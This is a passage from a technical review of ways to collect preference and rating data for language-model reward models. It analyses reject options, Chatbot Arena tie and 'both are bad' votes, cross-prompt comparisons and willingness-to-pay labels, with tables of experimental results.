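| Outcome | Best of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, calibrated thresholds |
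|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and accepted | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable but accepted | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Acceptable but refused | 74 | 73 | 548 |
| Unacceptable and refused | 177 | 192 | 336 |

The calibrated rule cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also refused 548 acceptable responses, about a third of the total, instead of 74. Rho calls the loss of quality negligible because the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but this average doesn't seem to penalize refusals. A company that can hand refused requests to a person might still prefer the calibrated rule.

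The middle column shows that the higher thresholds produced the whole reduction. Stopping early with a threshold of 0 was 22% faster than ordinary best-of-32 but gave slightly more false acceptances. Applying a threshold of 0.75 to ordinary best-of-32 might therefore be about as reliable as the calibrated rule, but Rho doesn't report that test.

The simulated annotators also made the task easy for the model. Their noise had exactly the form the model assumes, and their standard was 0 on every prompt. The experiment demonstrates well that best-of-n needs a higher threshold as n grows, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can learn real annotators' varying standards.

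### Labels that developers already collect

Some developers already offer a reject option and then discard the annotations that use it. HelpSteer2-Preference had the label "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, but Wang and colleagues excluded these labels before training.

Excluding pairs where annotators rejected both responses is reasonable if the goal is only to order responses, and it prevents the data from presenting a terrible response as chosen. Rho cites earlier work suggesting that this can improve DPO. But it also removes the information about where zero lies on the score scale. If a developer keeps a fraction k of the rejections and all the other choices, a formula that Rho takes from economics implies that every score rises by log(1/k). Keeping half the rejections raises the scores by 0.69, and keeping a tenth raises them by 2.3.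 With no rejections, the scores can rise without limit, so the zero means nothing. For the same reason, Rho warns developers not to rebalance a dataset in which rejections are rare or very common.

HelpSteer2-Preference may have had too few rejections to train on. Wang and colleagues don't report how many there were, but fewer than 10% of the tasks had under three usable annotations, and annotators had skipped some of those tasks.

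Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, lets users vote for either answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that 17.0% of 1.8 million votes logged from May 2023 to August 2024 were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ordinary ties.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes are used to calculate a Bradley–Terry rating for each language model. The Bradley–Terry model has no category for ties. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a common solution, recording a tie as one win in each direction. When Chen and colleagues calculated their own ratings from the log, they likewise counted both ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side, so a tie between two excellent answers affects the ratings in the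 same way as a tie between two useless ones.

The Arena team has also published a method that keeps the distinction. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a model that reads a prompt and predicts a score β for each of 130 language models on that prompt. They imagine an additional "bad" model with a score of 0, and set

P(both bad) = 1 / [1 + exp(β_A) + exp(β_B)]

This is the same as Rho's formula for rejecting two responses. Two language models with high scores are unlikely to get a "both are bad" vote, so Frick and colleagues can read a score as a sign of absolute quality. But the score describes how well a language model tends to do on a prompt, not how good a particular response is.

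The zero point in such a model can also move over time. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of language models with unchanged versions, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In the formula above, lowering both scores by about 0.5 would produce the same increase, so an answer that used to score 0.3 would now count as unacceptable.

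The order was much more stable. Among 2024 votes that favored one of the two answers, the stronger model's share showed no trend. People seem to have become harder to please without changing their minds about which answers were better.

Harder prompts don't appear to explain the trend, which remained at 1.57 points a month after controls for the prompt's language, topic, difficulty and length. The trend was 1.90 points a month among votes that seem to come from the same person, so subtracting a fixed offset for each rater wouldn't remove it. Chen and colleagues removed most of it by estimating each month's effect from other pairs of unchanged models, which reduced the average trend for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can do something similar by including a fixed set of old responses in each new annotation batch.

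Chen and colleagues also suggest asking annotators for a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability. For prompt B, this would record both that the first response is better and that neither is good enough. Annotators would give two answers instead of one, but they would only need to read the responses once.

### Comparisons across prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts provides information that same-prompt comparisons lack about how scores relate across prompts, and annotators do not need a rating scale. Suppose an annotator prefers the better response to prompt A over the better response to prompt B, and the reward model scores them 4 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for this comparison is 0.05. Adding 5 to all of prompt B's scores raises the loss to 2.13, so training now penalises the offset.

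Cross-prompt comparisons don't set a zero point, because adding 5 to every score on every prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged. They are therefore enough for pooled selection but not for deciding whether a single response is acceptable. They cancel a rater's general leniency when the same person judges both responses. If that person is severe only about programming answers, some of the severity will remain.

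Connecting all 7,221 pairs in the converted HelpSteer2 data would take at least 7,220 cross-prompt comparisons, but a neural network would probably need fewer because it shares parameters across prompts.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives another reason to recommend cross-prompt comparisons, which is that annotators may label them more accurately. Suppose response quality has variance V within each prompt, and average quality has variance τ² across prompts. The difference in quality between two responses then has variance 2V if they answer the same prompt, and 2(V + τ²) if they answer different ones. Larger differences are easier to judge, so annotators should make fewer mistakes on cross-prompt pairs.

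Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a gap of size g correctly with probability σ(g). If quality is normally distributed and V and τ² are both 1, annotators get 67.5% of same-prompt comparisons and 72.5% of cross-prompt comparisons right. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of distributions, cross-prompt comparisons are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt ones.

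The gain disappears if prompts don't differ in average quality. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in ratings was between prompts. If a similar share of the variation in true quality were between prompts, accuracy would rise only from 67.5% to about 70%. In HelpSteer2, where the share for ratings was close to zero, there would be almost no gain.

Larger gaps also have a drawback, because the winner of a very uneven comparison gives little information about the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues note that their own error bounds favour pairs fairly close in quality.

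Sun and colleagues tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, using six language models, two of Anthropic's datasets and 40,000 simulated comparisons in each case. They simulated the annotator using an existing reward model with added noise. They then trained new reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the chosen responses with the original reward model. The chosen responses scored higher when the new models were trained on cross-prompt comparisons than when they were trained on same-prompt ones.

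The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar. Sun and colleagues simulated this case by pairing the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Same-prompt comparisons then often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt comparisons still worked. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage shrank, but cross-prompt comparisons did no clear harm. Score differences in randomly chosen pairs were close to those in the similar pairs, so the benefit might be common in practice. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which compares methods for choosing what to label, also found that cross-prompt comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases, again with a reward model as the annotator.

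These experiments don't show that the new reward models learned correct levels. Both studies measured how well the models ordered or selected responses to the same prompt, and offsets can't affect those results. The simulated annotator is also a problem because it uses its own levels to compare responses to different prompts. If it learned from same-prompt comparisons, as many reward models do, some of those levels may be arbitrary, and the new model would learn them.

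It is also unclear how well people could answer such questions. The theory assumes that a gap of a given size is equally easy to judge within a prompt and across prompts, which seems optimistic for a choice between a correct tax calculation and a moving poem. Annotators would have to read two prompts instead of one.

Some comparisons would be easy, such as one between a dangerous medical answer and an excellent poem. For the others, a developer could ask annotators which response better meets its own user's needs. This question is easier to understand, but the answer depends on what the annotator thinks each user needs, much as Rho's zero depends on the standard for each prompt.

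### Paying for the better response

The third scheme measures how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. With w for this amount, they train a reward model to minimise

(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) − w)²

or train a language model directly with the DPO version, (βΔ − w)². An offset cancels out of both losses, so the amounts restore the size of the gaps but not the level, which is enough for ranking whole language models.

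Money works better for this than a rating scale, because five dollars is five times one dollar and a labeler can name a larger amount for a medical answer than for a film review.

Five labelers gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They estimated that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary comparison. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

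The labelers didn't actually pay, so the amounts they stated might be unreliable. Whitfill and Slocum reply that studies in experimental economics have usually found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would also do no harm, because multiplying all gaps by a constant doesn't change which language model is best. Uneven exaggeration would be harmful. For example, people might overstate what they would pay for safe medical advice because it sounds responsible, and understate what they would pay for a better joke.

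Labelers also differ in how much a dollar means to them, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This puts a person whose typical answers are $1 and $4 on the same scale as one whose typical answers are $10 and $40. With about 5,000 judgments per labeler, the standard deviations should be fairly accurate. But if one labeler happened to get more important prompts, dividing would wrongly shrink that person's amounts. Dividing also can't correct a labeler who states $10 for everything from a serious error to a deadly one.

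A labeler's leniency cancels out here too, but disagreement between labelers doesn't. Labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged, and each training example came from a single labeler.

Whitfill and Slocum then tested whether the amounts contain information that comparisons lack. They trained one model on the amounts and one on comparisons, and used both to predict amounts on held-out pairs. The model trained on the amounts had 56% lower squared error.

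This result is less impressive than it sounds. If a model's predicted gaps are as spread out as the true ones but unrelated to them, and the responses are in random order, replacing every prediction with zero halves the squared error. Training with squared error, unlike training on comparisons, encourages predictions closer to zero. The correlation between predicted and stated amounts would have been a fairer test.

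The best evidence comes from a small test with language models that differed on only three prompts. Labelers judged the responses both by comparison and by amount, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on the amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These sum to more than 100% because either answer counted as right when the labeler had no preference. People can apparently weigh improvements on different prompts against each other fairly consistently, which is also mildly encouraging for cross-prompt comparisons.

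A second experiment used simulated amounts, calculated from a reward model's scores. The language model trained on them had a 50% higher average reward than the one trained with DPO, and after 2,000 training steps it was already doing better than the DPO model did after 14,000. But the simulated amounts had none of the noise of human labels, and a reward model also did the evaluation, so the experiment shows what accurate amounts could achieve, not whether labelers can provide them.

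The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real amounts.

| Measure | DPO on comparisons | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
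| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

An AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated importance and separated substance from style. Training on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which fits the theory. But on ordinary accuracy, both methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied widely with β. At 0.01, training on amounts reached 65% and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both fell to 34%. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference there is about ten wins, which could easily be chance. The experiment with three prompts is fairly convincing evidence that stated amounts help resolve trade-offs, but the full training run is weak evidence that they produce a better chatbot.

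### Keeping the ratings beside the comparisons

A developer who already has ratings can also just keep them, which costs nothing but storage.

| Scheme | What it restores | What is still missing | Extra labour | Does a rater's leniency cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option | A zero at each prompt's own standard | A common level across prompts, and the order of rejected responses | One more button | No |
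| Cross-prompt comparisons | Links between prompts | A zero | A second prompt to read | Yes, if one person judges both |
| Willingness to pay | The size of gaps | The level | 6% to 10% more time | Yes, but differences in scale need correcting |
| Keeping the ratings | The level, rough gaps, and a zero if the scale describes one | Differences smaller than one point | None | No, unless the developer corrects for it |

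Ratings can replace much of the data that the other schemes collect. Setting a minimum rating of 2 on the HelpSteer2 scale works much like giving raters a reject button. If the dataset records who gave each rating, the developer can also create cross-prompt comparisons by pairing responses that the same person rated, which cancels that person's general leniency. These comparisons contain the noise of two ratings, and if raters judged each response partly against the other response to its prompt, the rating levels will be less reliable. But the comparisons need no further annotation, and nobody has to compare responses to unrelated prompts directly.

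Ratings are a poor substitute for willingness to pay if the developer needs to know which prompts matter most. They are also too coarse to separate similar responses, so it makes sense to collect some direct comparisons too. Wang and colleagues' best reward model learned from both ratings and comparisons. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, asks for comparisons only when responses have identical scores, which saves labour. Annotators then combine the scores and comparisons into one ranking and check it for contradictions. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, so this approach would have needed roughly a quarter as many comparisons.
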